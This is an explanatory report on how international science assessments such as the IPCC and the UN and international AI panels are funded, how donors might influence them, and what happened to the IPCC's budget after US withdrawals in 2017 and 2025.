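# Who Pays for International Science Assessments: Funding Sources and Financial Dependence

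## What does an international science assessment cost, and how can it be paid for?

An international science assessment is a review of existing research that experts prepare for governments. The experts do little or no new research. They judge how well published findings hold up and write their conclusions in a form that ministries and negotiators can use. The organisation that runs such a review is called an assessment body.

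The best-known international science assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose three working groups report every few years on climate science, the impacts of warming, and ways to cut emissions. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to reduce them. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) to write an annual report on AI's non-military opportunities, risks and impacts.

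The scientists who write international assessments mostly work unpaid. A handful of governments or foundations usually pay for the staff who organise the work, the flights, the meeting halls and the translators. This raises concerns about what the funders get in return, and what happens to an assessment when one of them withdraws.

International science assessments cost little. The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The French policy institute IDDRI estimated that IPBES, which does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate, needed about €50 million for all its activities from 2012 to 2020, and noted that a single G7 or G20 summit can cost that much or several times more. Most rich countries could fund a whole assessment body alone, but they could also stop paying their share without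 many voters noticing.

### Where the cash goes

The IPCC publishes its budget line by line, which makes it the best place to see what an assessment costs. In October 2025 the secretariat of the IPCC (2025), meaning the paid staff who organise the work, proposed a budget of 12.06 million Swiss francs (CHF) for 2026. Regrouped by type of cost, it looks like this:

| Item in the proposed 2026 budget | CHF | Share (rounded) |
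|---|---|---|
| Travel for participants from developing countries and economies in transition | 5,468,000 | 45% |
| Secretariat | 3,181,139 | 26% |
| Other costs of plenaries, author meetings and workshops | 1,390,600 | 12% |
| Editing, translation, publication and distribution | 862,690 | 7% |
| Communication | 526,760 | 4% |
| Software, data, audit, support for co-chairs and the rest | 634,928 | 5% |
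| Total | 12,064,117 | 100% |

Travel is by far the largest item. The secretariat estimates CHF 4,000 per journey, so the 2026 travel budget covers 1,367 journeys. A four-day plenary, where member governments take decisions, costs CHF 280,000 to run, at CHF 70,000 a day, plus CHF 480,000 for 120 journeys. Travel takes an even larger share at author meetings. For one meeting of the working group on impacts, the secretariat set aside CHF 520,000 for 130 journeys and CHF 88,400 for everything else. This travel money is for people from poorer countries and economies in transition, while everyone else needs a government or an employer to pay their fare.

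Salaries make up most of the secretariat line, at CHF 2.54 million. Another CHF 450,000 goes to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN weather agency that houses the secretariat in Geneva, for administrative services. The biggest publishing item is technical editing in five languages, at CHF 662,690.

One year's costs may not be typical, because spending depends on the stage the reports have reached. The secretariat expected to spend CHF 5.1 million on author meetings and workshops in 2027 but only CHF 1.3 million in 2028, when the drafting would be over. It expected spending on publications and translations to rise from CHF 300,000 to CHF 500,000 over the same two years, and plenaries to cost more because governments would be approving the finished texts. The budget is also an upper limit, so actual spending can be lower. The revised budget for 2025 was CHF 10.4 million, and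 actual spending was CHF 6.9 million, according to a preliminary count by the IPCC (2026).

The table leaves out one large cost. Each IPCC working group has a technical support unit, a team that helps the scientists in charge run the group, and a host government usually pays for it. The 2026 budget has no line for these units because most of the money never passes through the IPCC's own account. Japan's contribution does, so its size is public. In 2024 Japan paid CHF 990,930 for the unit that supports the IPCC's task force on national greenhouse gas inventories. If the three working groups' units each cost about the same (a guess, since their sizes surely differ), the four units together would add about a third to the budget. A unit can cost much less. IPBES budgets $150,000 a year for one, enough for a professional, a part-time assistant and their travel, and normally counts on a matching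 offer of similar size.

### The unpaid authors

The largest contribution is experts' unpaid time, which donor tables leave out. IPCC researchers volunteer hundreds of hours, according to Inside Climate News. In its *Financial and budgetary arrangements* (2021), IPBES assumed that its experts give between 10 and 20 per cent of their working time, and valued this at $5.4 million to $10.7 million for 2019 and 2020. Its estimate for the period since 2014 was $29.4 million to $57.7 million, compared with $41 million in cash contributions over the same years.

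The estimate is rough: the top of each range is almost exactly double the bottom, presumably because the range reflects little more than the two assumptions about working time. But even at the low end, the work cost about 1.7 times what the cash accounts show, and at the high end 2.4 times, not counting free premises or staff on loan. Universities and research institutes cover the difference, or scientists do by working in their own time. Unlike the cash, this subsidy is fairly safe in one respect, because it comes from so many employers that no single one could bring an assessment down by withdrawing it.

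### Ways of paying

An assessed contribution is a membership fee that a state is obliged to pay. The members agree on the total and on a scale for sharing it, so no state chooses its own amount. A state can pay late or leave the organisation, but it has no right to give less the next year. The IPCC has no income of this kind. Similar contributions from governments fund the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), which serves negotiations and does not produce assessments. The Express Tribune reported that nearly 200 countries had agreed on a core budget of €81.5 million for the secretariat for 2026–2027. That was a 10 per cent rise, while other UN agencies were suffering deep cuts.

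A voluntary contribution is money that a government or other donor chooses to give, in an amount it decides, and can stop giving. The UNFCCC's core budget of €74.1 million for 2024–2025 was fully funded, while its voluntary fund for extra projects had received only 60 per cent of a planned €215.6 million by the end of 2025. Part of that gap may reflect optimistic planning, since lists of projects seeking donors tend to be long. But an organisation that depends on voluntary contributions has to plan even its basic work around money it only hopes to receive. At climate talks in Bonn in 2026, an IPCC official said that only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Formal pledges can also go unpaid. Under its financial rules, IPBES removes a pledge from its records if the money is twelve months overdue, with one further year's grace in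 exceptional cases.

Donors can also earmark their money, which means requiring it to go to a named theme, project or organisation. The IPCC's revised 2025 budget includes CHF 904,508 for the Malaysian part of one technical support unit, all from contributions that Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had earmarked for that purpose. The secretariat could not have spent this money on plane tickets or translation, even if funds for those had run short.

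In-kind contributions are staff, premises, travel or services that a supporter provides instead of cash. The supporter decides what to offer and can withdraw it. The IPCC depends heavily on these contributions. WMO pays the salary of the secretariat's head and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) pays the deputy's, while China, Japan and Spain each provided the facilities for a meeting in the first half of 2025. When such support shrinks, the recipient has to cover the cost itself. In the 2026 budget, for example, the IPCC has to pay CHF 300,000 from its own money for administrative work that WMO used to provide free. The UN Panel relies on similar support. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* records that the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find the Panel staff support "within existing resources". The Assembly also encouraged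 states and others to help with matters such as travel through voluntary contributions that they make public.

Sometimes a single host government provides the core of an assessment's operation. The United Kingdom commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term host for it. This arrangement is quick to set up and needs no fundraising campaign, but it lets one government decide the amount of funding and end the support.

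A trust fund is an account that an international organisation holds for a stated purpose and that donors pay into. It is called pooled funding when the contributions are mixed so that nobody can trace a donor's money to a particular output. Each donor decides how much to contribute, but whoever governs the fund must approve the spending, so people who have contributed little or nothing may be able to block it.

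The IPCC came close to this in late 2026. Its members left a meeting in Addis Ababa in October without a budget for 2027, largely because they disagreed about when the next reports should appear and some thought particular budget proposals favoured a particular timetable. The IPCC had money in its account, but the secretariat may not spend it without an agreed budget, as the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained in a post quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In early December the members settled on a partial budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise".

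Private gifts come from foundations, companies or individuals. The giver sets the amount and can stop at will, and the recipient can refuse. Private gifts to the IPCC are tiny. The Trottier Family Foundation gave CHF 21,582 in the first half of 2025, and the smallest gift in the contributions table is CHF 50. Private gifts can be much larger. According to figures in the UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026), Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million and the Wellcome Trust $6.17 million of the $37 million that donors had paid by the end of August 2026. Including two smaller foundations, private donors had supplied just over half of that fund's income for the year.

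### Dependence and influence

Financial dependence on a payer is the harm that a body would suffer if that payer left. A payer's share of cash contributions is only a rough measure of it. Japan gave CHF 243,000 to the IPCC's trust fund in 2024, less than 5 per cent of the year's contributions, which makes it look easy to replace. But that total excludes Japan's payment for the technical support unit of the task force on greenhouse gas inventories, which was four times as large. If Japan withdrew, the working groups would be little affected, but the task force would be in serious trouble. The harm also depends on the body's reserves, since two years' spending in the bank would give it time to look for another donor, and on whether anyone else could take over the work at short notice.

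The IPCC secretariat's contingency plans show fairly directly what harm a budget shortfall would do. In March 2026 the IPCC estimated the cost of three versions of its 2027 work. With meetings in person and full translation, the year would cost CHF 9.8 million. Moving most meetings online and translating only the summaries and glossaries would reduce that to CHF 7.1 million. With every meeting online and no editing, translation or printing of the new reports, it would cost CHF 3.1 million. The IPCC could therefore continue on a third of its budget, with a secretariat and a website, but scientists and officials from poorer countries would no longer be able to attend meetings in person, and people who do not read English would be unable to read the new reports.

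Online meetings do not make up for those seats. Before the December 2026 session, which took place by video, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part, which is only one participant's count but is consistent with the warning.

Influence differs from dependence and needs separate evidence. A payer has influence when its money changes what an assessment covers, what it concludes or when it appears. A body may depend almost entirely on one government that never changes the text. A government that pays nothing may still have influence, for example by holding up a budget until it gets the timetable it wants.

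The two AI assessments come with assurances of independence. The UK government has stated that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the 2025 report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the secretariat does not direct the UN Panel's scientific work and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Both assurances come from the institutions that supply the staff. They may well be true, and outsiders can hold the institutions to them, but to check them, outsiders would need to see how topics, drafts and budgets changed, and at whose request.

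## How can a funder influence an assessment, and what evidence is there that funders do?

A funder can influence which questions an assessment covers, who takes part, or what the text concludes. Each kind of influence needs separate evidence, because a donor can choose an assessment's agenda even if every sentence in it is honest. If a government pays for an extra report on ocean chemistry and the authors review the field fairly, the government has changed the agenda, and perhaps taken staff time from another topic, without altering a finding. If the travel fund runs out and the African authors cannot travel, the donors have changed who takes part. The findings may change as a result, but that would need its own evidence.

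### Why money gives power

Much of the thinking about funders' power goes back to a 1962 paper by the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued that people have power only over particular others. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, give Emerson's definition, in which B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. That dependence grows with how much A wants something B controls, and shrinks with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Dependence also runs the other way, so a government that needs an assessment to justify its policies at home depends partly on the people who write it.

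Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, developed this idea into resource dependence theory, which explains what organisations do by who controls the resources they need. They argue that an organisation depends heavily on a supplier when the resource is important, the supplier can decide freely who gets it, and there are few alternatives. Importance includes both the resource's share of the organisation's total inputs and whether the organisation could carry on without it. A small contribution can therefore create a large dependence, as Japan's payment for the IPCC's greenhouse gas inventory unit does.

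A funder's influence depends as much on its freedom to withhold money as on the amount it gives. Jaquette points out that every organisation needs electricity, but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell it. Assessed contributions are somewhat similar, whereas donors can refuse to make voluntary ones.

Pfeffer and Salancik also expected power within an organisation to go to whoever brings in scarce resources. In an assessment body, a co-chair whose government pays for a technical support unit might carry more weight than colleagues whose governments pay nothing, even if that government never asks for anything. This is a guess from the theory, whose own evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, noted that the early tests compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms in them. The 1978 book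 reported how often competitors shared board members, a practice that American law had banned since 1914. The industry categories were so broad that they grouped perfume makers with paint makers. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, took up Pfeffer's own later complaint that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor".

Political scientists often start from delegation instead. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) gives a principal-agent account, in which a principal gives an agent conditional authority to act on its behalf and can take that authority back. The agent may then do things the principal does not want, which the account calls slack, either by putting in too little effort (shirking) or by steering the outcome towards its own preferences (slippage).

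They also distinguish discretion, the freedom the principal deliberately grants, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains after monitoring and pressure. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for particular results. Scientists could be in a similar position if they are free to choose their own methods but their secretariat needs next year's money from a government with strong views.

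The two accounts differ over who has power. Hawkins and colleagues hold that paying is not enough to make someone a principal. A legislator's principals are the voters, who can grant and withdraw authority, while campaign donors are third parties who may lobby the voters or the legislator. By the same reasoning, a foundation that gives money to the IPCC is a third party, and a donor government is one of many governments that hold authority together. In resource dependence theory, either of them has power if the IPCC cannot replace the money. A researcher who looks only at formal instructions from the member states would therefore miss most of the ways money might influence an assessment.

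### Six channels

A funder's threat to leave works only if the body cannot quickly replace the money. The funder signals what it dislikes, and the managers change course if they decide that doing so would be less harmful than losing the money. They also have to believe the threat, which is easier if the funder would lose little by leaving. According to Reinsberg (2017), in *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations*, small donors have little of this leverage because their departure would hardly affect the budget. The United States, by contrast, used its contributions to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries in the 1990s to influence policy at the Bank's main lending arm. A funder that has already stopped paying, as the United States has at the IPCC, can only offer to resume.

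Earmarking requires no threat, so a small donor can use it too. The donor offers money for a topic outside the general budget, and the secretariat accepts because it would otherwise get nothing from that source. It then hires staff and schedules meetings, and the topic gets a workshop or a report while topics without a sponsor wait. Other members find it hard to object because the money looks like a pure addition, but the same few managers have to supervise the extra work. The members as a group also lose some control. The political scientist Erin Graham explains in Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* that governing bodies in the UN system do not directly control earmarked money.

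A government can also supply or employ the secretariat staff, who prepare agendas, suggest reviewers, sort comments and often help with drafting. Each of these tasks involves small judgements that no rule settles, and staff whose next contract depends on a government have a reason to make those judgements in its favour. Staff on loan can also tell their government what is coming while there is still time to respond. Reinsberg cites work by Dijkstra on governments that build "shadow bureaucracies" to watch international organisations where they have strong interests. He also describes a World Bank programme that lets a donor pay for a post and have one of its own nationals fill it.

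A donor that holds back cash can harm an assessment even if it eventually pays in full. A secretariat that has not received the money cannot safely book a venue, so it postpones the meeting or moves it online. This delays the draft, and the report may miss the negotiations governments wanted it for. The annual accounts will still show that the donor paid everything it promised. Goetz and Patz argued in *Resourcing International Organizations* (2017) that whether money arrives in time deserves attention alongside its source, type and predictability.

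In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the UN itself was within months of running out of money. According to a briefing from Old Dominion University, much of the shortfall was due to countries that had not transferred money they had promised, above all the United States, with China and others also late. But governments also pay late for administrative reasons, such as a budget year that doesn't line up with the payment deadline, so lateness alone is weak evidence that they are trying to exert influence.

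Donors also affect who can afford to attend. At the IPCC's planning figure of CHF 4,000 per journey, a donor that withholds CHF 400,000 of travel money removes 100 journeys, about 7 per cent of those in the 2026 budget. All of them would have gone to people from developing countries and economies in transition. If those people are authors, their colleagues draft the chapter without their objections or the regional studies they know best. Richer governments pay for their own experts and can choose which ones to send. Withholding travel money has the same effect whether a finance ministry is cutting foreign spending across the board or trying to exclude certain people.

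Self-censorship is the hardest channel to detect. When a renewal is coming, staff drop an awkward topic or soften a proposal before anyone asks, because they know, or think they know, what the funder likes. A World Bank programme manager gave Reinsberg a hypothetical case in which a committee chooses between projects in Panama and Uganda. If the donors know Uganda better, they will look more critically at Panama, and Uganda is more likely to get the money. Reinsberg calls this "anticipatory obedience". Emerson had described a further step, in which the weaker party changes its values so that complying hurts less. People who have done this would truthfully tell an interviewer that nobody had pressured them.

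*A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021, early draft) uses a formal model to show that this can happen even when the secretariat does not share the funder's aims. The model has one powerful state, a group of ordinary members and a secretariat that recommends projects for a vote. Each project has a public value, which the members care about, and a separate political value to the powerful state. The secretariat can only estimate the public value. It wants the members to approve as many projects as possible and dislikes losing votes, but does not care which projects they approve.

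When a project's public value is high, the secretariat recommends it honestly. When the public value is moderate and the political value is high, the secretariat may recommend a project it would otherwise have rejected, even though the powerful state has not asked for anything. The other members tolerate this up to a point because the powerful state shares the costs. Better expertise reduces the bias because members can rely on the secretariat's judgement of public value, but it also gives the powerful state less reason to stay.

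If this result carried over to scientific assessments, a body might keep a large funder only by doing its job slightly worse. But the result comes from a model of development projects. The mechanism is plausible in theory, but it may not operate in any real secretariat.

### What researchers have found

Nearly all the evidence comes from UN agencies and development banks, where the sums are large and donors attach many conditions. In 2022 three donors supplied 38 per cent of all voluntary funding to the UN system, according to Global Observatory's *Why UN Financing Matters For Effective Multilateralism* (2024). Earmarked money made up 87 per cent of UNICEF's income and 97 per cent of the World Food Programme's.

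Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argued that restricted voluntary funding changes who governs an organisation. Members decide together how to spend compulsory dues, but each donor decides how its own restricted contribution is spent, so the UN becomes "increasingly bilateral". She illustrated the argument with the UN's own shift from compulsory dues to restricted gifts. *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* (Graham, 2017), a historical study of the UN's economic development institutions, examined the looser rules that give donors this control. It argued that the states with an incentive to introduce them were those that liked the UN and wanted it to do more.

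In *Financing the United Nations*, Bayram and Graham (2017) used two experiments and a history of American funding from 1945 to the 1980s to study why states give voluntarily. They found that states were more likely to do so when they disagreed with the governing coalition about what an organisation should do or what it should cost, and more likely to pay compulsory dues when they agreed. This matters for measuring influence because voluntary donors are disproportionately states that want to change something, not a random sample.

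The closest evidence on written findings comes from Reinsberg's study of the World Bank. In July and August 2013 he interviewed staff and donor representatives about trust funds, conducting 75 interviews in all. He chose the Bank as a hard case because it gets most of its income from lending and should be less exposed to donors than most organisations. Many interviewees agreed that donors used trust funds to push the Bank into new areas. The Nordic countries, for example, set up a fund to promote human rights. Medium-sized donors were keener to do this than the largest ones, perhaps because the largest had other ways to influence the Bank, as the American executive director told him.

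Interviewees worried most about the Bank's research and reports. In the 2013 financial year, the United Kingdom paid for almost all the work on the *World Development Report*, the Bank's flagship publication, and this funding caused heated debate on the Bank's board. One executive director was concerned that trust funds paid for half of the Bank's knowledge products. Staff complained that some donors wanted to "clear reports", and named the Swedish, British and Norwegian aid agencies, the Netherlands, the European Commission and South Korea. One programme manager said donors wanted to comment on research results before publication.

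Reinsberg did not compare drafts, so his interviews cannot show whether donors who wanted to comment on a text changed its conclusions. Some staff described refusing donors' demands, and a legal adviser doubted that trust funds could do much to change the Bank's policy agenda. Several interviewees, notably senior managers, said that donors did not interfere once a fund existed, but staff who ran programmes said otherwise. The programme staff were closer to the work, but both groups were reporting impressions.

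Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, provide much stronger quantitative evidence, but it concerns whether earmarking makes organisations perform worse. They compared 7,571 projects that five development banks and funds approved between 1990 and 2020, some with earmarked money and some without, and adjusted for country, sector and year. Donors might also favour projects that were bad from the start, so the researchers ran a second analysis that relied on differences in earmarking between types of loan.

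The World Bank's evaluators rated its work on earmarked projects only 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale, but supervising those projects cost about 1.5 times as much. The fall in ratings was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank, and it did not extend to ratings of what the projects achieved. On this evidence, the clearest drawback of earmarking is the added administrative work. In an assessment body with a small secretariat, staff would spend hours reporting to donors instead of helping authors.

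Malis and colleagues list studies of favouritism which found that the World Bank lent more, and paid out faster, to countries aligned with the United States. But the United States holds about 16 per cent of the Bank's votes and a large share of its capital, so such studies cannot easily separate the influence of its money from that of its votes. Goetz and Patz, introducing eleven papers on the funding of international organisations, found the effects of funding on the balance of power between organisations and their funders "far from clear-cut". They also complained about the data, since the UN system alone uses more than a dozen terms for types of contributions and budgets.

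None of these studies tests whether a scientific assessment's conclusions favour its funders. That would require recording who paid for each part of a set of assessments and comparing the funding with the conclusions, as research on industry sponsorship has done for individual studies. There is fairly good evidence that donors shape agendas, at least in development organisations, but the evidence that they shape findings consists mostly of staff complaints.

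### Counting donors

A donor has more control when it shares a fund with fewer others. *Which Donors, Which Funds?* (Reinsberg, Michaelowa and Knack, 2017) describes a trade-off in which having more donors spreads the cost but makes it harder for each to assert its own preferences. An assessment body that wants independence therefore has reason to want many donors. The number of donors can be misleading, though, when one of them gives most of the money.

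The effective number of donors corrects for this. Take each donor's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The examples below are invented.

| Donors | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five donors at 20% each | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | 5.0 |
| One donor at 60%, four at 10% each | 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40 | 2.5 |
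| The same four small donors after the large one has left, now at 25% each | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Five donors at 20% each, three of which act as one | 0.36 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.44 | 2.3 |

A body with one dominant donor and four small ones is about as concentrated as a body with two or three equal donors. In the UN system as a whole, three donors gave 38 per cent of voluntary funding in 2022, so the effective number of voluntary donors was at most about 21, even if every other donor was tiny.

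When the 60 per cent donor leaves, the effective number rises from 2.5 to 4.0, although the body has lost more than half its income. The effective number measures how concentrated the remaining money is, so it makes sense only alongside total income.

The effective number of donors also treats donors as independent, which they often are not. Allied governments may turn against an assessment together, and a recession can squeeze all their budgets at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, donors at the World Bank tightened their monitoring of trust funds at around the same time, according to Reinsberg. If three of five equal donors would leave together, counting them as one is more realistic and reduces the effective number from 5.0 to 2.3. But somebody has to judge which donors belong together, because the accounts don't show this.

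Earmarking can also hide concentration of funding. If five equal donors each pay for a different part of an assessment, the effective number of donors is 5.0 for the whole body but 1.0 for each part. The formula also excludes support that isn't recorded in the accounts, such as staff on loan or free premises.

### Is government approval the bigger problem?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, wrote that the IPCC's sharpest independence problem is its Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line, rather than its funding. A government can object to a sentence whether or not it has ever contributed money. The choice of experts may also matter more than money, since it can shape a report without any request from a donor. They observed that the UN Panel's preliminary report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk,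 which matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members.

The diplomats who set up the UN Panel seem to have shared this concern. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a limited role in guiding the Panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, by contrast, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries.

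This view is strong on findings, since an objection in an approval session can change the text directly, while none of the funding studies traces a changed conclusion to a funder. It is weaker on participation, because a delegation that cannot afford to attend can make little use of its right to approve the text. Tucker and colleagues still want the UN Panel to have ring-fenced or pooled funding, so that no government's support is tied to a particular output.

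Comparing experts' drafts with the approved summaries would not settle whether funding or the approval process influences assessments. Approval happens at the end, so its effects appear as differences between the two texts. Funding affects which reports are produced and who writes them, so its effects would already be in the draft. A researcher who compared only the two texts would almost always find that approval matters and funding does not, whether or not that was true.

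A better test would be to follow governments that sharply change their payments but keep their seats. If influence depends on money, a government that stops paying should get fewer of its topics onto the agenda and fewer of its comments into the text, whereas little should change if influence depends on membership rights. The test would also have to account for the size of each country's delegation and the number of scientists it has, since rich countries tend to have more of both.

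To test whether funders influence findings, a researcher could ask experts who do not know who paid for each chapter to compare its conclusions with the studies behind it. The researcher would then check whether chapters that relied on one government's money or staff lean further towards that government's position than chapters with pooled support.

Both tests need dated drafts, comments with names attached, and records of who paid, how much, when and on what conditions. The UN Panel's preliminary report named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, according to Tucker and colleagues, so outsiders could not yet apply either test to it.

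## Who pays for the IPCC, and what happened when the United States stopped?

The United States has given the IPCC more money than any other donor, but it stopped paying in 2017 and again in 2025, both times under President Donald Trump. After the first halt, other governments gave far more than the United States had withheld. After the second, the other donors' total barely changed, and the IPCC has been relying on its savings.

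### Where the money comes from

WMO holds the IPCC's cash in a trust fund in Geneva. The IPCC's description of the fund as "supported entirely by voluntary contributions from member governments" is nearly right, but the European Union, UNEP and the UNFCCC secretariat also contribute, and occasionally a foundation does too.

Other support bypasses the fund. WMO and UNEP, which set up the IPCC in 1988, pay two senior salaries at the secretariat. According to the IPCC's October 2025 budget paper, twelve governments host technical support units or help to pay for another country's. Seven are in Asia and the Pacific (China, Japan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand), and the other five are the United States, France, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. Little of this support appears in the fund's cash accounts. China, one of the twelve, gave the fund CHF 17,940 in 2024, about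 a third of one per cent of the total.

The budget paper also lists each donor's cash contributions since 1989. The table shows the ten largest donors of 2024, plus the European Union, which gave little that year but ranks second over the whole period.

| Donor | 2024 (CHF) | Share of 2024 | 1989 to June 2025 (CHF million) | Share of whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,445,000 | 27.3% | 53.4 | 30.1% |
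| France | 611,260 | 11.6% | 11.3 | 6.4% |
| Norway | 527,342 | 10.0% | 9.7 | 5.5% |
| Germany | 306,046 | 5.8% | 12.1 | 6.8% |
| Japan | 243,000 | 4.6% | 6.1 | 3.4% |
| Italy | 231,899 | 4.4% | 2.9 | 1.6% |
| UNFCCC secretariat | 228,562 | 4.3% | 12.5 | 7.1% |
| Spain | 195,464 | 3.7% | 3.0 | 1.7% |
| UNEP | 173,200 | 3.3% | 4.1 | 2.3% |
| Australia | 157,097 | 3.0% | 3.7 | 2.1% |
| European Union | 39,532 | 0.7% | 12.6 | 7.1% |
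| All others | 1,131,479 | 21.4% | 45.9 | 25.9% |
| Total | 5,289,881 | 100% | 177.2 | 100% |

Twenty-nine donors paid into the fund in 2024, but because their contributions were unequal, the effective number of donors was only 8.7. Without the American payment, the effective number would have been 13.3, but the fund would have received 27 per cent less money. The IPCC depended much more heavily on the United States in 2016, when the American share was 45 per cent and the effective number was 4.5.

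The table understates Japan's support. It leaves out CHF 28 million in payments for the greenhouse gas inventory unit, which the secretariat listed separately until 2013. With that money included, Japan would be the second-largest donor since 1989.

Figures for a single year can mislead too, because some donors give unevenly from year to year. The European Union contributed CHF 3.1 million in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, and almost nothing in 2024. Part of that change may be due to accounting, because the secretariat counts some grants as income only once the IPCC has met the donor's conditions.

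The IPCC's donor list shows that 62 of its 195 member countries had contributed money by June 2025, so 68 per cent never had. This contradicts a claim that over 80 per cent of members have never contributed. That figure does fit 2024 alone, when only 26 governments paid and 87 per cent gave nothing.

Some of the 62 have given very little. Cambodia has paid CHF 438 in total, Azerbaijan CHF 904, and Saudi Arabia CHF 16,500, all of it before 2010. India and Brazil have never paid into the fund. But the list leaves out the authors and meeting halls that countries provide, so a country that has paid no cash may still have contributed a lot.

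### The first halt

The United States gave CHF 1.96 million in 2016 and nothing in 2017. The table compares its contributions with everyone else's, in millions of Swiss francs.

| Year | United States | All other donors | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 45% |
| 2017 | 0 | 4.62 | 0% |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 13.38 | 3% |
| 2019 | 0.38 | 5.02 | 7% |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 3.41 | 18% |
| 2021 | 1.31 | 5.34 | 20% |
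| 2022 | 1.40 | 6.59 | 17% |
| 2023 | 1.35 | 7.46 | 15% |
| 2024 | 1.45 | 3.84 | 27% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 0 | 3.8 | 0% |

The fund's income rose by 5 per cent in 2017 even though it lost its largest donor. The other donors nearly doubled their contributions, and four countries accounted for about two thirds of that increase. The United Kingdom raised its contribution from CHF 139,000 to CHF 597,000, Norway from CHF 58,000 to CHF 455,000, Sweden from CHF 80,000 to CHF 393,000 and Switzerland from CHF 100,000 to CHF 365,000.

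The jump in 2018 is partly an accounting effect. When a donor promised money for several years, the secretariat often recorded the whole sum in the year of the promise. France's entry for 2018 is CHF 5.5 million, of which CHF 4.7 million arrived in four equal payments from 2019 to 2022. Each payment was about 59 per cent of the US contribution in 2016. Denmark promised CHF 1.5 million on similar terms. Mexico gave CHF 476,711 in 2018, after giving a total of CHF 44,224 over the previous three decades, and Russia made its first pledge, of CHF 300,000.

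The United States paid nothing for only one year, then resumed in 2018 at about a fifth of its old level. It gave the fund CHF 1.5 million from 2017 to 2020, CHF 6.2 million less than the CHF 7.7 million it gave in the previous four years. Over the same period, other donors' recorded contributions rose by CHF 15.3 million. Even without the French and Danish instalments that arrived after 2020, that increase was about twice the drop in US contributions.

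Several governments multiplied their contributions in the same year that the American money stopped, probably at least partly in response. But not all of the increase was a response to the United States. The IPCC was in the middle of an assessment, when donors may be readier to give, and some of the pledges may have been in preparation for years.

The IPCC kept producing reports while the United States was paying a fifth of its earlier contribution. Member governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, one on land in August 2019 and one on oceans and ice in September 2019.

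The replacement money probably also left the IPCC with savings. The fund began 2025 with CHF 17.8 million, enough for more than two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. The pandemic must have helped too, since it moved meetings online and saved money on travel, the IPCC's largest expense.

### The second halt

The US government stopped paying again in 2025. *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put the loss at $1.7 million a year, the average US contribution under President Joe Biden. The IPCC's accounts show an average of CHF 1.38 million for those four years, which is close to the Lowy figure when converted to dollars.

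Total contributions fell from CHF 5.3 million in 2024 to CHF 3.8 million in 2025, a drop of roughly CHF 1.5 million that almost exactly matches the missing American payment. The other donors gave CHF 3.84 million in 2024 and about the same in 2025. Some may have given more and others less, but together they replaced none of the American money.

A few governments responded in 2026. *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend environmental negotiations, records that South Korea promised in March to double its contribution and Sweden committed to raising its own by 150 per cent. Measured against the two countries' usual contributions, these increases total roughly CHF 250,000 a year, about a sixth of the American payment. In 2017 the British increase alone was worth CHF 458,000, but the British delegate told the 2026 meeting that the United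 Kingdom was reviewing its contribution.

Nobody stepped in this time, perhaps partly because a body with CHF 14.7 million in savings looks less urgent than one that cannot pay its staff. Competition for money may also have played a part, since the United States has cut its support for much of the UN system and every agency that lost money has been appealing to the same few rich governments. Both explanations are guesses. Those governments can certainly afford the sum, and according to the Lowy Institute, IPCC chair Jim Skea pointed out that a handful of them could cover it.

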